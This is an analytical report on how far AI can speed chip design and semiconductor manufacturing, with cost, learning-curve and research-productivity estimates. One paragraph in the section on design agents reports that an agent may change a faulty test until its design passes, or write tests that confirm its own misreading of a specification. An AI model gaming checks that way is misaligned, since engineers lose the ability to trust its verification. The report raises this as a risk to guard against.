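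McNerney and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend in the coal price to the fact that traders can buy and store coal. If everyone could see that coal would be much more expensive in ten years, speculators would buy it now and push today's price up. But this argument rules out only large changes that people can foresee. Depletion and better mining methods also affect the price, and McNerney and colleagues find it curious that the two stayed so evenly balanced for 130 years. The American price, like the British one, therefore doesn't show clearly how much improvements in mining helped.

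Wind power may be approaching a similar floor for a different reason. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the cost of installation and other equipment has not fallen. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, the panels and the rest of the system have both become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that turbines got cheaper largely by getting bigger, which made them harder to install, whereas solar panels stayed about the same size.

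### Why complicated designs improve slowly

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) propose a mathematical model of why some technologies improve faster than others. The model treats a technology as a set of connected parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version, which gives that part and the parts connected to it new random costs. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of those parts goes down.

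With a single isolated part, the chance that a random new version is cheaper is proportional to the current cost c, and a success cuts the cost in half on average. Cost therefore falls at a rate proportional to c², which means that it is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. If each change affects d parts, all of them need a good draw at the same time, and the chance of success falls as c to the power d. After many attempts,

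cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve an individual part. With γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if the parts are independent, but eight times as many if each change affects three parts. If γd is 3 and attempts keep pace with production, cost falls by about 20% with each doubling, a common figure in real learning curves.

Most designs have some parts that are harder to change than others. In the long run, these parts make up most of the cost, so the whole technology improves only as fast as they do. If there is just one such part, progress comes in rare, large jumps.

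The model explains the shape of learning curves, but the paper does not test it by comparing real designs. It also assumes blind trial and error, whereas engineers know a good deal about which changes are likely to work. In this model, AI could speed progress by making simulation cheap enough to allow many more attempts, but with three connected parts, a thousandfold increase in attempts would lower cost only tenfold. AI could lower cost further by helping to reorganise designs so that their parts are less connected. Chip designers did something similar when they began to reuse finished blocks, which accounted for much of their productivity gain in the 1990s.

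### Research effort and Moore's law

Production is only a rough measure of the effort that goes into improving a technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research directly, by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the "effective number of researchers", or how many such workers the budget could have hired. Dividing by the wage keeps rising salaries from counting as more research, and it converts laboratories and equipment into an equivalent number of people. Research productivity is then the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers.

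For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the relevant research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers from 1971 to 2014. Transistor density grew by a steady 35% a year, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, halving roughly every ten years. The paper finds declining research productivity in every other field it examines, including farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. The blog Nintil notes that a later study applied the same method outside the United States and got similar results.

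The chip figures give an r of about 5, meaning about 5 doublings of performance for each doubling of research. Research effort increased 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21.5 times in the same 43 years. Strictly, r refers to cumulative research, but when research grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) lists estimates for other sectors from Bloom and colleagues next to learning-curve figures from Nagy and colleagues. It describes all of them as gains per doubling of production, but the Bloom estimates are per doubling of research. The table below separates the two and converts each figure into the number of times cost halves, or performance doubles, each time production or research doubles.

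| Sector | Input measured | Improvement per doubling of input |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Cumulative production | 0.1–1 |
| Energy | Cumulative production | 0.1–0.5 |
| Hardware | Cumulative production | 0.4–1 |
| Agriculture | Research | 0.1–0.5 |
| Whole economy | Research | 0.3 |
| Chip density | Research | 5 |

Chips are the extreme case only when their progress is measured against research. They stand out much less when it is measured against production, because the output of computing hardware grew far faster than the research behind it.

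### Why high returns did not bring acceleration

Chip technology had an r of about 5, far above the threshold of one at which a technology that does its own research speeds up. Yet its progress was steady for decades, because doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers working on the next one. The number of people and laboratories grew by about 7% a year, and multiplying that by 5 gives the observed 35% yearly rate of progress.

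Steady progress also depended on that growth in staff. If research effort had grown at 7% a year until 1971 and then stayed flat, cumulative research would have risen only fourfold by 2014, and density would have doubled about 10 times instead of 21.5. The rate of improvement would have fallen from 35% a year to about 9%.

Better chips caused some of the growth in research, since they brought in more revenue and chipmakers spent part of it on research. But even if they had caused all of that growth, each 1% gain in density would have raised research effort by only 0.2%. Multiplied by an r of 5, that is just enough to sustain steady progress but not to accelerate it.

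If AI did all the research, and the amount of research grew in proportion to performance, each doubling of cumulative research would take a sixteenth as long as the one before with an r of 5, and about 70% as long with an r of 1.5. Errors in r therefore change forecasts a lot.

The count of researchers is one possible source of error, because it depends on which companies are included and leaves out universities and government laboratories. But r compares doublings, so a large error in the growth of research would change r by a much smaller factor. If research had grown 100-fold, r would still be above 3, and if it had grown only 8-fold, r would be about 7.

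Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It estimates that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and argues that it is unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes many more researchers than the first doubling did. This is a fair criticism of using constant percentage growth as the standard, but it does not change r, which relates density to research without assuming that either should grow at a particular rate.

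A bigger problem is that r, like a learning curve, is a ratio of two smooth trends. Some of the progress in chips came from physics, chemistry and optics developed elsewhere, and would have arrived however many people chipmakers hired. If this accounted for half the progress, as time did in the wartime factories, r would be about 2.5. A trend of 7% a year also can't show what would happen if research effort doubled in a few months. Thousands of additional researchers, human or artificial, might duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines.

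Transistor density also leaves out memory speed and the cost of making each wafer, both of which matter for AI. Density has been growing more slowly in recent generations, so an estimate based on the latest years would probably give a lower r. All these corrections together would have to cut the estimate for chips by four-fifths to bring it down to one. For the economy as a whole, r is only a third, so better methods alone would not produce acceleration there even if AI did all the research.

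### Four historical loops compared

The gains in the table below are calculated from shares of cost, so they leave out the value of having a pump or a design program at all. The lag for solar panels is the time they take to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and for breeder reactors it is the time they take to double their fuel.

| Loop | Gain | Lag | Ceiling | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
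| Steam and coal | 0.04–0.08 | Often decades | Pumping's share of mining cost | Hand-cut coal, deeper seams |
| Solar panels | Under 0.01, later 0.08 | 5 years, later 1 | Energy's share of system cost | Other costs were larger |
| Breeder reactors | At most 0.05 | About 20 years | Uranium's share of power cost | Cheap uranium, unreliable plants |
| Computing | At most 0.05 | About 4 years | Distant physical limits | Fabs and human researchers |

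## Tests and uses of AI in chip design

For decades, engineers used software to draw and check circuits but made the design decisions themselves. Since about 2020, chip companies have let AI make some of those decisions, first about where to place a chip's parts and more recently about the code that describes a whole processor. Some of these chips have been built, so one can estimate how much the AI contributed.

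### From specification to finished layout

A chip project starts with a specification, which architects use to decide what parts the chip needs. Engineers describe those parts in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the kind of description Intel's engineers used to draw the circuits of the 80286. Other engineers verify the code, and software turns it into gates and a layout. If a signal arrives too late for the intended clock rate, the engineers change the layout or the code and repeat the later steps. When the design passes every check, they send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

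Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that developing a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. They say verification often accounts for more than half of the cost. They work for Verkor, which builds AI design agents, and cite no source for these figures, but other industry estimates of the cost also run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

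A single tape-out can cost tens of millions, so mistakes that reach the factory are expensive, and they are also common. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that chips become about 50% more complex each year, while designers become only 20% more productive. At those rates, the engineering effort per chip grows by 25% a year, and a tool that tripled productivity once would offset about five years of that growth.

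### Google's placement system

Before software can place millions of gates, someone has to decide where a chip's large blocks go. A design may have hundreds of these blocks, most of them memories. Bad positions lengthen the wires, which slows signals and wastes power. In 2020 Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that treats the problem as a game. A neural network places one block at a time on a grid. Once all the blocks are placed, a conventional method arranges clusters of gates around them, and a formula scores the result on estimated wire length and the crowding of cells and wires. Reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to repeat moves that led to good scores.

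Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as human ones in power, speed and area. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older methods did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the test had been unfair because the critics had not pre-trained the network on other chips, had stopped training too early, had used much less computing power, and had tested it on outdated manufacturing technologies. They reported that, on one open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

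The critics, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, repeated their comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They used the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They mainly compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, the method of random changes that Intel used for the 386. Annealing gave shorter wires in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip missed its timing targets by less in six of the nine. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. The table shows the results for a four-core processor in an older, 45-nanometre technology.

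| Method | Google's score (lower is better) | Wire length (metres) | Power (watts) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 896 |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 25.9 | 4.47 | – |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.02 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 3 |

The human layout had the worst score of the four but used less wire and less power than AlphaChip's. A system that learns to improve the score can therefore produce a worse chip. The difference in computing time matters little, because at the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run $36, both negligible in a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

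Google kept using AlphaChip on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, 15 in the v5p a year later, and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. The Decoder reports that these layouts shortened wires by 3.2% in the v5e and 6.2% in Trillium, compared with layouts by Google's engineers. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that MediaTek, which makes phone chips, extended the method for its own products. In a blind internal trial at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. The tools' licences forbid publishing such comparisons in detail.

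Both sets of results can be right. Google trained its network on earlier TPU blocks, which outsiders don't have, and the network may be much better at blocks of that kind. Google's use of the layouts in production chips is good evidence that they were at least good enough to manufacture, since Google had far more at stake in the chips than in a research paper. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best conventional tool, because the published comparison is with Google's own engineers.

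Either way, the gain was small. In the table, the human layout has 22% less wire than AlphaChip's but uses only 2% less power. In a smaller 7-nanometre processor, annealing cut wire length by 13% and power by 0.4%. At these ratios, Trillium's 6.2% cut in wire length would save between 0.2% and 0.6% of the power used by those blocks, though shorter wires may also have allowed a faster clock.

### Better circuits

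In AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. In 2025 Google researchers gave it a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from the TPU. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, the ordinary synthesis software found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip probably gained nothing from AlphaEvolve's change.

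Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that TPU designers now use the system regularly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. This may be the same circuit as in 2025, and Google has not said how much area or power it saves. The clearest saving in engineers' time is for cache replacement policies, the rules for which data to keep in fast memory. AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, which had taken people months.

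Academic results for similar methods vary with how good the starting circuit is. *EvolVE* (2026) compares evolved circuits with manual designs. For an image-processing circuit, the search came within 1% of the manual version. For matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, it cut delay by 12% without using more area, and for another common AI operation it cut area by 6% at the same speed. These results all come from design tools, not from chips.

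Commercial optimisers have reached far more products. Tom's Hardware reports that customers of Synopsys, one of the three main design software companies, have sent more than 100 chip designs for manufacture using its DSO.ai, which searches for better settings for the company's other tools. Synopsys claims that engineers became more than three times as productive and that chips' power use fell by up to 25%. The 25% is the best result among many customers, and one can't tell what a typical chip gained without knowing how carefully engineers had tuned the earlier settings.

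### Agents that write hardware code

Since 2025 companies have moved from optimising single steps with AI to using agents, AI systems that write code, run design tools, read the results and try again. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word request for a simple processor with a five-stage pipeline into a finished layout in twelve hours. It wrote its own tests, compared the processor with a standard simulator after each instruction, and traced one failure to instructions that should have been cancelled after a jump but still ran. The design reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 requested, and Krishna and colleagues compare its speed to that of an Intel laptop processor from 2011.

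The agent laid out this processor for an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and no factory has made it. It measures 70 micrometres on a side, so about 170,000 copies would fit on the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Processors of this type are also a standard university exercise, with many published examples for a language model to learn from. Verkor has since used a second version of the agent to design, in 80 hours, an accelerator for running AI models, a result that *CHIA* (2026) cites.

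*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) came a step closer to making a chip, because its agents ran their designs on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as running instructions out of order, and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, and in some runs a stronger model planned and reviewed while a cheaper one wrote the code. According to the log, there were 115 simulations and 40 FPGA implementations but only 4 runs on the board.

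Agents still fail most of the time on harder work. In October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells such agents, released a test of AI chip design. The best agent, running Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The chief executive of ChipAgents said the company had made the test difficult on purpose. A low score on a new test is a poor predictor of next year's scores, because models have often improved quickly once a test exists.

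The software companies are selling agents anyway. Synopsys plans a general release of seven specialised agents by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, also by Downing, finds that the agents from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens differ in how much they do alone but all still depend on older design tools. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies are also building a model to operate those tools.

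Synopsys has claimed a speed-up of up to 50 times in producing validated RTL code. Wang warns against taking this to mean that a whole chip can be designed that much faster, because claims differ in their baselines and in what they count as acceptable, and the rest of the project takes as long as before. If the accelerated work takes up a fifth of a project's time, a 50-fold speed-up shortens the project by just under 20%.

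Wang also notes that an agent may misread a specification and then write tests that confirm its misreading. Having several models check the work is only a partial safeguard, since they may all miss the same errors. An agent may also change a faulty test until its design passes. He would therefore keep the tests and acceptance rules out of the agent's control, and measure how long it takes to get a change that is good enough to accept.

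### OpenAI's own chip

The best evidence from an actual AI chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run its models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record, and that its models had sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. Both timelines are fast by industry standards, but OpenAI also had an experienced team, plenty of money and Broadcom's help with the physical design, and nobody has published what the schedule would have been without AI. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI.

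OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI help reduced the area of the chip's vector units by 8% and of its matrix engines by 10%, and also improved their timing and power. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that the savings let the team fit more computing into the chip.

The same announcement reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Very little of that advantage can be due to AI design, because Jalapeño uses newer memory than Blackwell and OpenAI designed it only for running language models. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin is the fairer comparison. Jalapeño still does more work per watt than Rubin, but about the same amount per dollar.

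OpenAI taped out the chip in November 2025, so the models that helped design it date from 2025 or earlier. Evidence from manufactured chips always concerns models that are at least a year old, and current models could probably do more.

### Companies founded to close the loop

*RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes several start-ups that want AI to design the chips it runs on. The creators of AlphaChip founded Ricursive, which investors have valued at $4 billion. Others include Architect Labs, Cognichip and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, whose plans include chip design. Cognichip claims to cut design times from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

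These claims and valuations concern what the companies might do, and none of the accounts describes a chip that any of them has sold. According to the article on Huxiu, companies selling agents or training environments will earn money sooner than those designing whole chips. Established chip companies hold most real designs and are unlikely to share them with a competitor. This shortage of data may also partly explain why models write hardware code less well than ordinary software.

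### Cheaper design or a better chip

Borivoje Nikolić, who teaches electrical engineering at Berkeley, compares AI to Moore's law, which companies have used either to make the same product more cheaply or to add features that were impossible before. Using AI to design the same AI chip more cheaply would save very little. OpenAI, for example, plans to deploy its Jalapeño chip at gigawatt scale. If the chip cost between $400 million and $725 million to design, and servers for one gigawatt cost $32 billion, the figure Foxconn's chairman gives for Nvidia systems, then design is 1 to 2% of the cost of the servers. If the servers cost half as much, design would still be under 5%. The share falls with each additional gigawatt. Since servers make up 60% of the cost of compute, free design would lower the cost of compute by about 1%.

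Design takes a larger share in the chip industry as a whole. The article on Huxiu puts the cost of design labour at more than $80 billion a year, which would be 14% of chip sales in 2022 and a smaller share of today's higher sales. Cheap design would therefore matter most for chips that sell in small numbers, many of which no one makes today because they would cost too much to design. AI developers might order separate chips for different kinds of models, and each might do its job better than a general-purpose chip.

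Getting more computing from a chip can save more than shrinking it, because the rest of the data centre then does more work too. If the vector units and matrix engines filled half of Jalapeño's main die and all shrank by 10%, OpenAI could make the die 5% smaller. But memory accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, so this would save at most 2% of those costs, or about 1% of the cost of compute. If OpenAI instead filled the freed space with more units, the chip could do 11% more arithmetic with the same memory, rack and building. Each calculation would then cost 10% less if arithmetic were the bottleneck. The gain is smaller when a model writes text one word at a time, because the bottleneck is then usually memory.

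The table applies the same reasoning to the other results. It assumes that all costs except servers, 40% of the total, fall in proportion to the chip's power use, which overstates the savings.

| Improvement | Chip made? | Largest reduction in the cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip: 6.2% less wire in Trillium | Yes | 0.2% |
| Jalapeño: smaller circuits, smaller die | Samples | 1% |
| Jalapeño: smaller circuits, more of them | Samples | 10% |
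| DSO.ai: 25% less power, best case | Yes, but not known for AI chips | 10% |
| Design at no cost | Hypothetical | 1% |

Where power is scarce, cutting a chip's power use by 25% also lets an operator run a third more chips on the same grid connection. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is limited by data-centre power rather than by its budget.

Even an 11% gain equals only about four months of Moore's law. To speed up progress, AI would have to find such gains in every chip generation, on top of what engineers would have found, and find more of them as it improved. Forethought's estimate that chips could improve 100-fold with current manufacturing methods would allow for that. But no one has measured φ, the extent to which better AI increases the useful research done on chips. To measure it, researchers would have to give comparable design tasks to weaker and stronger models and track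 the results through to manufactured chips.

### From benchmark to silicon

Gains measured on a benchmark are smaller in the finished chip, for several reasons. A later tool may make the same improvement anyway, as with AlphaEvolve's first circuit. The benchmark score may predict the final result poorly, as with AlphaChip's layouts. The improved block may also be too small a part of the chip to matter.

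Wang describes how hardware tests for AI have become more realistic. Early tests compared short pieces of generated code with a reference, while in newer ones the AI must repair existing hardware projects or take a design from specification to layout within a fixed budget. None of them checks whether the manufactured chip works. An agent that does well on them has probably saved engineers some time, but a company would still want to verify the full design before paying for a tape-out.

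### From tape-out to supply

Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, and systems were starting to reach customers about ten months later, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI's Jalapeño taped out in November 2025. OpenAI had samples running in the lab by June 2026 and plans to deploy the first chips by the end of the year, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output only at the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out. Until then, OpenAI has to test the chip, prepare its software and build up production. It also sent the factory a revised version that delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first.

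From first hiring to large supply, Jalapeño will therefore have taken about 40 months, of which design took 16. If AI had done all the design work overnight, the chip would still have taken two years. If AI chips double in performance every two years, getting each generation 16 months sooner would make the best available chip about 60% better at any given date. But that gain comes only once, because design time can't fall below zero.

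AI can improve the programming of existing chips much sooner than it can improve the chips themselves. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on the Jalapeño chip as code written by OpenAI's experts. Shan and colleagues report that the chip's throughput more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks. AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently.

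## AI in chip factories

AI could shorten the wait between tape-out and large-scale supply, or make each chip cheaper, if it helped companies run fabs better, develop manufacturing processes faster or build new fabs sooner. How much it could save depends on where a fab's money and time go.

### What a wafer costs

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Machines cover the wafer with a film, print a pattern on it by lithography, and etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines implant charged atoms that change how the silicon conducts, heat the wafer, clean it and polish it flat. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, for a total of hundreds of steps. Specialised companies often do the final testing, cutting and packaging.

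McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* models a Taiwanese fab that makes 400,000 wafers of 28-nanometre chips a year. These chips are an older type common in cars and industrial equipment.

| Item | Share of wafer cost |
|---|---|
| Equipment | About 35% |
| Materials, such as blank wafers, gases and chemicals | 25% |
| Construction | 10–15% |
| Electricity and other utilities | 10–15% |
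| Maintenance and labour | The rest, with labour under 10% |

AI chips come from newer fabs with more expensive machines. The research firm TechInsights estimates that equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost of TSMC's wafers and labour less than 2%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*.

If AI and robots did all the work in such a fab for free, a wafer would cost 2% less. Because servers make up 60% of the cost of compute, compute would become at most 1.2% cheaper. Cheap electricity would not save much more. Even in the older fab, halving every utility bill would cut the cost of a wafer by only 5 to 8%.

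Using the machines better saves more than replacing the workers who run them. If equipment and buildings make up 70% of the cost of a wafer, and better planning gets 10% more wafers from the same plant, the cost per wafer falls by about 6%. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters even more. If it rises from 60% to 70%, each working chip costs 14% less.

New fabs show the same effect in reverse. Zuhair reports in *TSMC’s U.S. Expansion Crushes the Company’s Chip Margins* that depreciation per wafer is four times as high in TSMC's American fabs as in Taiwan, because fewer wafers share the cost of the equipment. TechInsights puts the total cost difference at under 10%. If equipment is two-thirds of the cost, a fourfold rise in depreciation would triple the cost of a wafer, so the two figures can't apply to the same conditions. Zuhair's figure may be for a fab that is still increasing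 production, and TechInsights' figure for one that is running normally.

### Labour outside the fab

Most of the work that goes into a chip happens outside the chip factory, or fab. The most advanced fabs print their finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The German company Zeiss supplies the optics. According to a Zeiss press release, the newest optics resulted from a quarter of a century of research and the work of around 1,200 partners. Building a fab also takes a lot of labour. McKinsey Global Institute finds that a fab building costs at least twice as much in the United States or Europe as in Taiwan.

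AI that replaced labour at all these companies could therefore lower the cost of a wafer by far more than 2%. But it would have to do many kinds of work, from grinding mirrors to purifying gases, and the companies would have to pass on their savings. ASML earned €5.0 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Its gross margin was 57.5%, so making and servicing its products cost 42.5% of sales. If AI halved that cost, ASML could lower prices by about a fifth and earn as much as before.

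ASML would have little reason to pass a saving on to its customers, because it has no direct competitor and could keep the saving as profit for years. In a conference call transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that the company prices its machines by their value to customers, and that the current market gives it more flexibility on price.

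### An experiment in developing a manufacturing process

Before a fab can run a new process, engineers must find settings for each step. A plasma etching machine has controls for pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and engineers typically try about a hundred combinations, or recipes, out of possibly many trillions. Each test costs more than a thousand dollars for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, turned this work into a game to test whether algorithms could do it more cheaply. They noted that automating such work might bring AI closer to building more of itself.

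The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. A simulator calibrated on real data calculated the shape of the hole each recipe would produce. Players paid $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes they submitted, and finished when every measurement of the hole was within tolerance. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of succeeding.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part. The three seniors spent about half as much as the three juniors to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues then tested three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. Each version ran 100 times, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The team stopped most runs at $105,000 but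 let one continue, and it reached the target for $739,000.

When the algorithms instead took over from the expert partway through, they had the expert's data and a range of settings that the expert considered sensible. The best algorithm then reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, including the expert's spending. Narrowing the range alone raised a random recipe's chance of success ninetyfold, to 0.27%.

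Engineers did well early in the search because they knew roughly how a plasma behaves. Close to the target, they struggled to get all the measurements right at once, since they nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. The algorithms changed many settings together and needed fewer tests at that stage. But when they took over at the earliest handover point, even the best-performing algorithms beat the expert in fewer than half of their runs. After the best handover point, each further test by the expert cost more than it saved.

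The game simulated only one step and left out some of the variation in real wafers and machines. But the algorithms started with no knowledge of etching and could not use the pictures of the hole that the engineers saw. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with prior knowledge of etching could take over earlier. Current language models have learned a good deal of plasma physics from the literature, so they might do much better early in the search, where the 2023 algorithms failed.

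A saving of $53,000 is tiny for a chipmaker. If AI saved that much on each of a hypothetical 300 plasma steps in a new process, the total would be $16 million, about a tenth of the price of one EUV machine, which BCG's *Navigating the semiconductor manufacturing costs* put at more than $150 million. AI in process development would therefore have to save time or find better processes to make much difference to the cost of chips.

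The experiment doesn't show a saving in time. The algorithms submitted one recipe per batch, while the engineers averaged four. At the game's prices, $50,000 pays for ten batches of four recipes or 25 batches of one, so a cheaper search can take more batches. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once might save both money and time, but Kanarik and colleagues did not test one.

Lam was already applying the lessons to its own development work when it announced the study, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). The abstract of a Materials Research Society talk, MRS (2024), argues that simulated data can help even when the simulator's predictions are not exact. A review of defects in the light-sensitive coating for EUV lithography, *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, proposes a system that would detect slow drifts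 in the process and correct the settings during production.

### AI in working fabs

The clearest speed-up is in computing lithography masks. Nvidia announced in 2023 that its cuLitho software, which runs on graphics processors, did this about 40 times as fast as software on ordinary processors and could cut the work on a mask from two weeks to a night. These are the supplier's own figures, and most of the gain comes from using different chips, not from AI making decisions. The speed-up saves chipmakers little money, because mask computation is a small part of their costs. But it could shorten the delay by nearly two weeks when a test chip fails and engineers have to change its masks.

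Fabs also use AI to check wafers. Measuring a wafer takes time, so fabs measure only a sample. "Virtual metrology" software estimates the film thickness on every wafer from the sensor readings of the machine that deposited the film, so the fab can adjust the machine sooner. The Korean memory maker SK hynix said in 2023 that such software had reduced variation in its film deposition by about a fifth and improved yield. This result comes from SK hynix's own production lines, but SK hynix also founded the company that wrote the software.

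Suppliers' statements are often less specific. ASML says its partnership with the French AI company Mistral will improve its machines' performance and its customers' yields, according to I-Connect007, but this is a goal rather than a measured result. Samsung announced in 2025 that it would install more than 50,000 Nvidia processors for its chip production, partly to run digital models of its plants so engineers can test changes before making them. Chipmakers treat yields as trade secrets, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much these projects achieve.

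Queueing theory offers a rough guide to what better scheduling and maintenance could achieve. Wafers spend much of their time in a fab waiting for machines. The average wait for a machine that is busy a fraction u of the time is roughly proportional to u/(1 − u), multiplied by a measure of how irregular arrivals and processing times are. The term u/(1 − u) is 9 at 90% use and 19 at 95%, so fabs leave some capacity idle to avoid excessive waits.

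Breakdowns are a major source of irregularity. If AI predicted them well enough to halve the irregularity, a fab could run its machines at 95% of capacity with about the same waits as at 90%. It would make 5.6% more wafers, and if 70% of its costs were fixed, each wafer would cost nearly 4% less. This one-time saving is about twice what TSMC would save if labour in its fabs were free.

### How long new fabs take

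McKinsey Global Institute finds that fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, while those in the United States and Europe typically take more than 24 months. These figures exclude design and permits, though permits add only a few months because companies can apply for them during construction. The first fab in a new place can take even longer. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

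In the growth equation for capital that builds more of itself, with k at 1 per year, cutting the lag from 24 months to 14 raises growth from 43% to 54% a year. American and European builders could achieve most of that improvement without AI by working as Taiwanese builders already do, if their laws and workers' hours allowed it.

A fab that has started production still has to reach a good yield. Fabs commonly need a day to a day and a half for each mask layer, so a chip with 89 masks, like Nvidia's H100, takes three to four and a half months to make. Engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see its full effect, although they learn something sooner from partly processed wafers. Experience at other fabs helps a great deal. Xataka On's *TSMC Has Always Claimed Making Chips in the U.S. Is More Expensive* reports that early production in Arizona did better than at comparable Taiwanese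 fabs, which suggests that a company can transfer a proven process without repeating most of the learning.

### The supply of lithography machines

New fabs for AI chips also need EUV machines. ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard (low-NA) machines in 2026. It planned to raise that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30% in 2028, to about 110. By October it expected demand to exceed this capacity in both years and was looking for ways to add more in 2028. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

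ASML is getting the extra output from its existing clean rooms. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is cutting the time from the start of assembly to shipping from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If parts arrive on time, the same rooms can then produce about 40% more machines. ASML is doing this by testing less and giving production some of the space it used for research. Neither measure needs AI, but the loss of research space may delay experiments that would have improved later machines. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

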